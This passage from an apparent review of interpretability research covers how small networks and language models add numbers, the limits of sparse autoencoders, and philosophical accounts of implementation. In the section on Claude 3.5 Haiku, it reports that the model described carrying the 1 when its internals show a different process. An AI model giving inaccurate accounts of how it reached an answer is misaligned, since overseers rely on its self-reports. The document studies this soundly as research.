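The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of n. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for n = 113, and eight are enough for n = 12,769 (113 squared). The number of frequencies in trained clock, pizza and plain MLP networks also followed a logarithmic curve, except in MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which used nearly every available frequency.

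This result is informative because neither the clock formula nor the pizza formula specifies how many frequencies a network will use. But the template that unifies the methods specifies little else. It requires about log n frequencies and, for each one, neurons that are active on different groups of neighbours. It doesn't specify whether the network multiplies coordinates or averages points, so it can't be used to predict which networks will fail on nearly opposite numbers when reduced to a single circle.

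McCracken and colleagues compare the template to a standard method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but two programs can follow the same general method and still fail on different inputs, so the unification doesn't refute Zhong and colleagues. The number of algorithms depends on how much detail the description keeps, as it did when Sun and Toneva grouped hand-coded networks into either two algorithms or six.

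### A claim that the clock does not occur

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim: clock and pizza networks are nearly the same even in detail, and the clock does not arise naturally. They start from the observation that a first-layer neuron's input is close to a sum of two waves, where θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers on the circle:

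cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

If the shifts φ and φ′ are equal, this becomes:

(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ

The two brackets are the coordinates of the two points' vector sum, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. Every neuron with this frequency then depends only on the midpoint. If the shifts vary independently, the neurons together preserve the positions of both numbers, and their values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

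This derivation alone cannot rule out the clock, because it assumes that a neuron's input is a sum of one term for each number, while the clock needs products of the two. The case against it depends on measurements, which are fairly strong. In a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the clock, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to one group of neurons with the same frequency, and the points formed the pizza's disc. Across 703 trained networks, the shifts followed almost the same distribution with ordinary attention as with equal attention. MLPs that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together formed a torus.

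But these measurements mostly concern what enters the first layer of neurons, while Zhong and colleagues tested the final scores. One of their tests measured how much the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs, on a scale from 0 (heavily) to 1 (hardly at all). The result was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Similar first layers do not explain this gap, because two networks can begin with the same midpoint and process it differently.

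The scores alone are not enough to identify the mechanism either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores from the clock and pizza formulas and found that each formula explained 81% of the variation in the other's scores. A good fit to the clock formula is therefore weak evidence unless a researcher also tests the pizza formula. The trained networks in the same paper, which added numbers modulo 31, got between 0.976 and 0.990 on the distance test, so their outputs looked very much like a clock's. But their neurons had separate weights for the two numbers, the arrangement in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus. A network can apparently produce clock-like scores without using the clock's multiplication.

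In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work had not fully explained how the neurons combine. In their networks, each neuron gives a noisy answer, but the neurons' shifts are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels in a kind of majority vote. The resulting score is highest at the correct answer, with smaller false peaks at the doubles of the two inputs. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the highest peak is at 14 and the false peaks are at 10 and 18. Neither the clock formula nor the template of approximate cosets predicts these false peaks. He, Wang and colleagues derived them for networks that square their inputs and use all the frequencies equally, so the false peaks may not appear in networks that use only a few frequencies.

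### What counts as the same solution

Much of this work tested whether networks trained on the same task learn the same solution, a hypothesis called universality. The answers depended heavily on what each team counted as a solution. Chughtai and colleagues described solutions in terms of representations, and concluded that networks share a general method but differ in which representations they use. Zhong and colleagues found several algorithms when they classified networks by how they combine two points, while McCracken and colleagues found a single algorithm when they described networks in terms of approximate cosets.

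Researchers who describe the same mechanism in different terms can count different numbers of circuits. Stander and colleagues found circuits based on the ten symmetries of a pentagon, which form a subgroup of S₅. The neurons in these circuits matched one representation in some runs and a different one in others, but the circuits behaved identically. A researcher who counts representations would report two circuits, while a researcher who counts cosets would report only one.

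McCracken and colleagues go further and conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. They cite the coset circuits as refuting the claim that composition by representations is universal. But finding cosets does not rule out representations, since the neurons that Wu and colleagues explained have both properties. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, still describes the networks in terms of representations. It also notes that two networks that fit their training data equally well can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs if they have learned different algorithms. A description that merges the clock and the pizza may leave out detail needed to predict that behaviour.

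## Do accounts of addition in large language models conflict?

Unlike the small networks in these disputes, which learned only one operation, pretrained language models learn addition along with everything else in their training text. Researchers have given three accounts of how they add. In one, the model places numbers on a helix and rotates them. In another, many neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and together make the right answer more likely. In the third, the model estimates the size of the sum along one path and looks up its last digit along another. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp. Tracing 36 + 59 through all three accounts shows that they have more in common than those labels suggest.

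### Rotating numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, after a short instruction such as "Output ONLY a number." GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Every number in these sums is a single token, so the models never had to combine separate digits.

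They described the activations for a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix. Addition would then work as in the clock method, once for each period:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What the angle shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the answer is odd |
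| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | its last two digits are 95 |

The angles for 195 would be the same, so the model needs the straight component to tell the two numbers apart. The straight component alone would not be precise enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line very closely to GPT-J's number representations (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along this line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

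To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the new number's activations with the helix fitted to the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21. Restoring the original number's actual activations raised it by 8.34, keeping only the nine directions in which activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit raised it by 3.09. The helix did worse than the nine directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably leaves out something the model uses for those tasks.

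In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices representing the two numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons was enough for the model to solve 80% of the problems. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced those neurons' inputs with waves fitted to them, the model kept about 75% of that performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the MLPs combine the helices for the two addends into a helix for the sum. They suspect that the model multiplies sines and cosines, but could not isolate that calculation. This step distinguishes the clock from the pizza in small networks, so the evidence supports a helix for the sum much better than it supports the clock. The sum's helix also explained less of Llama's behaviour, and they think Llama probably uses modified methods.

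### Many simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two sizes of Llama 3. They used bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and all four basic operations, and kept only those the model solved.

In Llama 3 8B, a probe could read the answer reliably only from layer 16 onwards. In those later layers, 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers and compared the plots with a list of simple rules. They counted a match if a rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule.

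For 36 + 59, the relevant neurons might respond to an even first number, a second number between 50 and 60, a result between 90 and 100, or a result ending in 5. None of these patterns gives the answer alone, but only 95 fits the last two, so it gets support from both. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics".

Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applied. Accuracy usually fell less on other problems. It did not fall to zero, because the model uses several rules for each problem. When Nikankin and colleagues chose neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem, removing 25 per layer brought Pythia's accuracy close to zero.

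This account does not explain the model's mistakes well. Nikankin and colleagues expected that too few neurons would apply to the problems the model got wrong, but in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more neurons applied to the wrong ones. Those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, but this is nearly the same as saying that the model got the problem wrong. The remaining 9% of the important neurons had no clear pattern. People had also chosen the list of rules by looking at the neurons.

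### A rough size and a last digit

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59 when given the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In its attribution graph, features for the approximate size of the two numbers lead to a feature for sums near 92. On another path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. A third path has intermediate precision. Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so the rough size and the last digit are enough to determine 95 without a separate carrying step. When researchers at Anthropic asked the model how it got 95, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which doesn't match the graph.

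The feature for the pair "6 and 9" works like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such an entry. A feature adds a number that depends on *a* to one that depends on *b*, and becomes active if the total is high enough. Call these numbers f(a) and g(b), with any constant included in f. Then:

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

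Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each input number and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two totals add up to the same amount as the first two. No feature of this kind can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two such totals, which avoids the constraint, so Llama may have less need for a lookup table.

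Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features. Reversing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. Disrupting the last-digit path left the size estimate mostly intact, and disrupting the size estimate did not change the last digit. These interventions are good evidence for separate paths, but only for one sum. Connections between features suggested a similar structure across all 10,000 two-digit sums. The graph also describes a stand-in for the model, and the largest stand-in for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%.

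### One neuron, two descriptions

Much of the apparent conflict concerns how to describe the same neuron. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to both 06:00 and 16:00 in questions about time. One could describe it as a test for numbers ending in 6, or as a wave that peaks at those numbers:

cos(2π(n − 6)/10)

This wave equals 1 when *n* ends in 6, 0.81 when it ends in 5 or 7, and −1 when it ends in 1. A neuron that subtracts 0.9 from the wave and applies ReLU would therefore respond only to numbers ending in 6, like the logical test. The descriptions differ below the threshold, because the wave brings numbers ending in 5 or 7 closer to activating the neuron than numbers ending in 1, while the logical test treats all wrong digits alike. The procedure that matched neurons to rules used only the problems that activated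 each neuron most, so it could not detect this difference.

The two paths in Claude also have counterparts on the helix. The straight component and the long period represent the rough size, while the short periods represent the last digit. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Tianyi Zhou and colleagues that found a similar split in a fine-tuned GPT-2 model, whose MLPs used low-frequency waves to approximate the size of the answer and whose attention used high-frequency waves for remainders. Ameisen and colleagues consider their features broadly consistent with both other accounts.

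Some findings are harder to translate. The list of rules includes remainders after division by 7 and 13, but the helix has no component with either period. Claude has important features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, and Ameisen and colleagues could not describe these features as waves. For reasons like these, Nikankin and colleagues consider waves only part of the mechanism.

### Errors and unseen numbers

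A model that adds using a general rule should make different errors from one that adds using stored patterns. If the rule rotates numbers, the errors should follow from the geometry of the helix. A model that uses stored patterns should fail wherever the relevant patterns are missing or weak.

When GPT-J answered incorrectly with a number, that number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The helix explains this well. As a simplified calculation, suppose the model adds up the clock method's cosine scores for the four circles:

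| Distance from the correct answer | Total score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 3.81 |

An answer that is off by 10 matches the correct answer exactly on three circles and is only 36° away on the fourth. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J is generally biased towards smaller answers, which would explain why more errors were too low than too high.

But the other accounts predict the same errors. If the size estimate for 36 + 59 is 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 85. If the neurons for results between 90 and 100 respond weakly, the neurons for results ending in 5 still support 85 and 105 as much as 95. Errors of 10 are therefore evidence that GPT-J handles the last digit separately from the size of the result, a claim common to all three accounts.

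Missed carries could also make answers 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to at least 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among these errors than among others. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, did find carrying errors when Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer digit by digit. They propose that the model keeps a continuous estimate of the carry and rounds it down. For the carry into the tens column of 36 + 59, the estimate would be 15/10 = 1.5, well away from any whole number. For 36 + 54 it would be exactly 1, so slight noise could turn the carry into 0. The best account of addition may depend on whether a model handles numbers whole or one digit at a time.

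The evidence about unseen numbers is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers below 100, and it still worked in patching tests on the other 20%. This shows that the representation is regular, but the model had almost certainly seen the held-out numbers too during training. They also found a sharp break in GPT-J's representations at 100, so the helix for two-digit numbers doesn't simply continue to larger ones.

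Stored patterns can cover new cases, since an entry for 6 and 9 applies to any numbers that end in those digits. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for 6 and 9 active when Claude completed a citation of a journal's 36th volume with the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The addition method taught in school combines a memorised table of digit sums with a general procedure, so a model that uses a table may still be following an algorithm.

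### Tests on a single model

As of December 2026, no study appears to have tested all three accounts against each other on the same model. Feucht and colleagues came closest by studying how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating around the circle on which it represents months. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 or sometimes 114, two numbers that have the same angle on every circle whose period divides 100.

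They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that account for most of the MLP's contribution to addition. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, every neuron shifts the activations in its own direction on a circle, and the combined shift points to the sum. Neurons that look like separate heuristics can therefore work together to produce the waves in the helix account. This partly explains how a model builds the helix for a sum, though Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times their normal size to steer the model's answers reliably.

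The months task also shows why an account of addition may not predict a model's errors. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the same model answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but did worse on larger sums. Feucht and colleagues found that even when the model gave the wrong month, its activations often contained the correct sum. For example, it could compute 30 for "twenty months after October" and then fail to convert 30 to June.

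*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) studied heuristic neurons in three Llama 3 models. The same neurons were important for equations, word problems and Python code. When a model solved an addition in one format but not another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one corrected the answer in more than 97% of cases. Since both runs used the same numbers, the copied activations may simply have carried over the answer, which would be consistent with all three accounts.

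A direct test would be to fit each account to a model's answers on some sums, then use it to predict which other sums the model gets wrong and what it answers instead. Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Nikankin and colleagues, ran their patching experiments only on problems that the models had solved, so those experiments could not test the accounts this way.

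## Do the tools find only the structures they assume?

The three accounts of addition came from three different tools (fitted waves, a list of rules and transcoders), and each account has the form its tool was built to produce. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in sparse autoencoders, a common tool for breaking activations into features.

### Directions that are off or partly on

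Like a transcoder, a sparse autoencoder computes a long list of numbers z that are mostly zero, but it uses the list to rebuild its own input x:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec

Each entry of z, called a latent, has a fixed direction d. Training keeps most latents inactive by either penalizing their sum or capping how many can be active.

Each latent is either zero or positive. At zero, it resembles a wire carrying a 0 in a Boolean circuit, and researchers often describe a latent by the texts that activate it. But unlike a bit, a positive latent can vary in size.

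Some features don't fit this picture. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the language model Mistral-7B places the months on a ring. If only one latent can be active at a time, rebuilding every point on a ring to within 10% of its radius takes 32 evenly spaced directions, and rebuilding it to within 1% takes 315. If two latents can be active together, three directions can rebuild the whole ring exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi proved more generally that if a feature fills d dimensions and at most k latents can be active, with k smaller than d, the number of directions needed for a relative error ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k).

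The penalty on the sum of the latents also encourages splitting. Rebuilding a point of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular directions requires two latents of about 0.71 each, for a sum of 1.41. A single latent whose direction points at that point needs a value of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that, for moderate penalties, adding such a direction lowers the loss even when the existing directions cover the feature.

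In Mistral-7B, researchers selected 77 latents that responded to month names, and the 12 most important supplied only 28% of the set's activity. They also trained an autoencoder that switches whole groups of directions on and off. One group contained the complete ring of months in calendar order. In comparisons on GPT-2, this design reconstructed activations less accurately than an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

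### Encoders as projections

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, explain how an encoder's design limits what its latents can represent:

1. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant, which gives one score per latent.
2. It replaces this list of scores with the nearest list in an allowed set. Mathematicians call this a projection.
3. The allowed set determines the shape of the region of activation space in which each latent is active.
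4. A latent can stand for a single concept only if its region covers that concept and excludes the others.

The table applies three common designs to the scores (3, −1, 0.5, 2, 1.5). JumpReLU combines two projections, but the reasoning is the same.

| Encoder | Allowed outputs | Result | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no negative numbers | (3, 0, 0.5, 2, 1.5) | a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
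| JumpReLU | zero, or anything above a threshold (here 1) | (3, 0, 0, 2, 1.5) | the same |
| TopK | at most k positive numbers (here 2) | (3, 0, 0, 2, 0) | concepts differ in angle and have equal dimension |

With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active when one weighted sum is high enough, so the region of inputs that activate it is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With TopK, the latent's weighted sum must also be among the k largest. This allows more complicated regions, but every input gets the same number of active latents, regardless of how many are needed to represent it.

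Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data that broke each assumption. In one test, the concepts were clusters of points in a plane, and no straight line could separate some clusters near the centre from the rest. They scored each latent with F1, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of the concept's examples that it detects. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. A latent would score 0.5 if it detected every example of a concept but also activated on twice as many examples of other things.

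In another test, five clusters filled 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK's error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension. The other designs got below 20% for nearly all the clusters at nearly every setting, because they could use more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues then built SpaDE, an encoder whose latents respond to an input's distance from learned reference points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane. Its latents were also the most selective for parts of speech in a small transformer and for image classes in a vision model. But SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and in the plane it split one cluster in two. All these tests used concepts that never occur together, unlike many concepts in ordinary text.

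### Reading latents in groups

If researchers can read several latents together, Hindupur and colleagues go too far in concluding that a sparse autoencoder determines what can be seen at all. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a concept surrounded by others on a plane. The best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405, but requiring seven latents to be active at once raised the score to 0.887. Each latent ruled out different neighbours, so the group worked like an AND gate. This method can pick out only shapes without dents or holes, because each latent's boundary is flat. No such group can pick out a ring while excluding a concept at its centre.

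The number of active latents also affects what researchers find. When about two latents were active per input, 59% of overlapping artificial concepts in ReLU autoencoders and 76% in TopK autoencoders had the same description as another concept. When about 64 were active, roughly three quarters of the concepts had descriptions that contained no other whole concept.

Some of the structure in these descriptions was false. The artificial concepts had no parents or children, but the autoencoders arranged them in a hierarchy. The regions for concepts near the centre covered 92–95% of their neighbours farther out, compared with 70–73% in the other direction. A researcher who didn't know how the data were made could have concluded that the concepts themselves were hierarchical.

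Zhang and colleagues found a less obvious mismatch in 36 autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each autoencoder and letter, they looked for a latent that represents tokens starting with that letter, and they found a close match in only 5% of cases. The closest latent for *b* also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to detect a *b* near the start of a token. A rule for *b* scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. A test built around the expected concept can therefore fail to show that the latent represents a slightly different one.

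### Curves spread over many latents

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied features that form curves and surfaces. An autoencoder can represent such a shape in three ways:

- **Capture:** the same few latents are active everywhere on the shape, and their values give the position.
- **Shattering:** different latents respond to different parts, with little overlap.
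- **Dilution:** many overlapping latents respond, and no small group covers the whole shape.

In one experiment, researchers mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and trained TopK autoencoders on the mixtures. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active at once. With fewer, they shattered the shapes, and with many more, they diluted them.

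Llama 3.1 8B has similar curves for concepts such as temperature, age and the days of the week. These curves affect the model's behaviour, since moving an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on this model and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Rebuilding a curve still took many more latents than the curve had dimensions, which suggests dilution. On the curve for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade, much as the number helix separates the last digit from the rough size.

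Despite this mismatch, the autoencoder's latents must together still contain the curve if they rebuild the activations accurately. The mismatch matters when researchers interpret or change one latent at a time. A latent for one part of a curve has no obvious meaning without its neighbours, and increasing it can push the activation off the curve.

Researchers can sometimes recover the curve after training. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. They used it to group the latents and recovered the curves for temperature and colour. They also found a curve they had not looked for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They consider the method unreliable because many latents respond to several things at once. Even so, a tool built around single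 directions can help researchers find structures that its design does not assume.

### Tokens treated as independent

An ordinary sparse autoencoder processes each token's activation separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show what this implies by interpreting the training loss as a statement about probability. The penalty for a text is the sum of the penalties for its tokens, which corresponds to multiplying separate probabilities:

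P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × … × P(z_T)

The autoencoder assumes that the latents at one token are independent of those at the others, and that the number of active latents follows the same distribution throughout a text. Neither assumption fits language models well. In the models Lubana and colleagues measured, the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in an activation. Activations also varied in more dimensions later in a text. Lubana and colleagues also proved that if the limit on active latents is too low for the data, even neighbouring points will activate different latents. This may help explain why replacing a word with a synonym changed so many of the top features in Ladner and Althoff's tests.

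Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that an attention step predicts from earlier tokens and a new part that a sparse autoencoder describes. It reconstructs activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. The table scores how closely each set of latents matches the slowly and quickly changing parts of Gemma-2-2B's activations. A score of 1 means that the two have the same pattern of similarities between tokens.

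| Latents | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Temporal method, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal method, new part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens within the same event and changed between events. This is weak evidence that the method found the events, because any average over earlier tokens tends to change slowly.

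A better test used a small graph with a word at each node. The researchers gave the model a 500-step random walk on the graph, and the model began to predict legal next steps. The graph's shape was visible in the raw activations, so it was not an artifact of the temporal method. The predictable part preserved the shape clearly, while ordinary autoencoders preserved only some of it. Replacing the last token's representation with the one for another node changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine nodes. The same replacement did not work with the latents of ordinary autoencoders.

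The temporal method still assumes that the new parts are independent of each other. In a late layer of Llama, the predictable part contributed much less, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary autoencoders may suit such layers better.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, used a simpler assumption about time. They trained a fifth of the latents to have similar values on neighbouring tokens and left the rest unconstrained. The resulting latents contained more information about a text's subject and source, with little loss of information about parts of speech. In one variant, they compared each token with a random earlier token instead of the previous one. This change to the assumption raised the accuracy of probes for the source by 0.11 and lowered accuracy for parts of speech by 0.10.

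Smoothness can also be a poor assumption. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that latents for concepts often activate at scattered positions. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns a timescale for each latent from the data instead of deciding in advance which latents should change slowly. These timescales resemble the time constants that researchers measure in recurrent networks.

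### Planting known structure

Every measurement method has assumptions, and researchers can test them by planting a known structure in artificial data and checking whether the method recovers it, as in the tests with clusters and curves. These tests can also show whether a method works when its assumptions are true.

False assumptions about geometry can't be the only reason that sparse autoencoders miss features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, each with its own direction and only about 34 active at a time. Sparse autoencoders were designed for this situation, yet the best design had an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available. The autoencoders had only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real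 models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results, using 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 3,200 latents in each autoencoder. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

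Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They kept each latent's direction close to a random starting direction throughout training. These restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones on standard tests:

| Test | Restricted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions predict when a latent is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
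| A single latent identifies a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing latents edits one fact and leaves others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, which left up to 36% of their squared length free to learn. Completely fixed directions did worse at rebuilding activations and editing facts. Still, the small gaps show that a high score on these tests doesn't establish that the directions belong to the model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses planted data to check the tests, by scoring a perfect autoencoder and several deliberately damaged ones. A sound test should rank the perfect one first and the damaged ones last.

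Results from tests with planted features carry over to real models better as general patterns than as exact numbers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reproduced several patterns already known from language models. For example, the Matryoshka design, which makes its first latents rebuild the activation on their own, had the best latents even though it reconstructed activations poorly. But in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, it was one of the three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the features. The two tests differ in their data, their scores and the number of latents per feature, so the best design in one planted test may not be the best for a real model.

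Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that real models may contain structures nobody has thought to plant. They suggest planting several kinds of structure and checking which one makes autoencoders behave as they do on real models. The study of curves did part of this when it found signs of dilution in both its artificial data and Llama. But that match doesn't identify the structure in Llama, since other structures might also spread a feature over many latents.

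## Can evidence show that a network implements one description and not another?

How complex a computation appears depends partly on how someone records it. Kolen and Pollack showed this in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (1993) with a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes *r* if it is on the right and *l* if it is on the left. The dot spends equal time on each side, so each turn gives a run of *r*'s followed by an equally long run of *l*'s, give or take one. They treated each turn as a sentence and collected the sentences from wheels with many different speeds. A single wheel whose speed changes slowly gives the same kind of collection.

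No finite automaton can recognise this language, just as none can recognise brackets that nest to any depth. A machine with a stack, a pile of symbols in which only the top one is accessible, can recognise it by adding a symbol for each *r* and removing one for each *l*. Theorists call languages of this kind context-free.

Now suppose the observer divides the circle into right, centre and left regions. Each sentence then has three runs of nearly equal length. A machine with a single stack uses up its record of the r's while checking the c's and has nothing left to compare with the l's. Recognising these sentences requires a more powerful machine that can move back and forth over a memory as long as the sentence. The language is one of the context-sensitive languages, a larger class than the languages a single-stack machine can recognise.

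The wheel is the same in both cases, and it contains no stack. Kolen and Pollack considered the objection that the dot's speed and angle together act as a stack, and replied that a real stack can add and remove arbitrary symbols. They concluded that a physical system has no complexity class until an observer decides how to measure it. The observer must also decide which sentences to pool. With two regions, a wheel at one fixed speed produces at most three different sentences, which a finite automaton can recognise.

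### Rocks and automata

Kolen and Pollack mention broader claims by two philosophers. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every open physical system can be interpreted as any finite automaton, and John Searle claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him must be running the word processor WordStar. Both philosophers were criticizing a simple theory of implementation, which *Computation in Context* (2024) sets out. On this theory, a system implements an automaton if someone can label its physical states so that they follow one another as the automaton's states do.

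A rock can meet this condition. When the parity automaton reads 1011, it passes through the states even, odd, odd, even and odd. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so any five of its successive states, s₀ to s₄, are all different. If "even" means s₀ or s₃, and "odd" means s₁, s₂ or s₄, the rock goes through the automaton's states in the right order. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* points out that a list of consecutive integers would work equally well, because the mapping only lists the steps of the computation.

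The labels cover only what happened. If the third symbol had been 0, the automaton would have stayed in "odd", but the labels don't specify what the rock would have done. Chalmers (1996) argued in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam's argument fails and points to the need for a better account of implementation. In Chalmers's account, as Geiger and colleagues summarise it, the automaton's state has several parts. Each must correspond to a part of the physical system, and the causal relations among the parts must match.

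Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argued that, over a limited period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the sequence of states the automaton passes through. Someone who only watches a system sees only a trace. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argued that even under theories like Chalmers's, one physical system can implement several automata at once. That possibility is the more pressing problem for neural networks, since nobody doubts that they compute something.

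### Matching interventions

Researchers can rerun a neural network as often as they like and change any activation, so they can test causal relations directly. Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise. It says that a network implements an algorithm if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. This means that changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same values as translating the change and running the algorithm with it.

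Take a network that computes XOR for two inputs, A and B:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B)

h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

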